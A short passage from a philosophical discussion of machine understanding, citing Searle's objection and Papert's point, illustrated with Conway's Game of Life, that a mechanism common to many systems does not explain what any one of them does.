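Searle would reject this argument even if the simulation were perfect. If he is wrong and a simulated mind does understand, the argument still shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training on text will produce them or that any existing model has them.

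Papert criticised both neural-network researchers and their rivals for thinking that a mechanism common to many systems explains what each of them does. He writes that knowing how life began does not tell us what a tiger looks like. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, can also simulate any Turing machine. If some starting pattern made the grid understand English, the explanation would be that pattern rather than the rules, because the grid follows the same rules from almost every other pattern without understanding anything.
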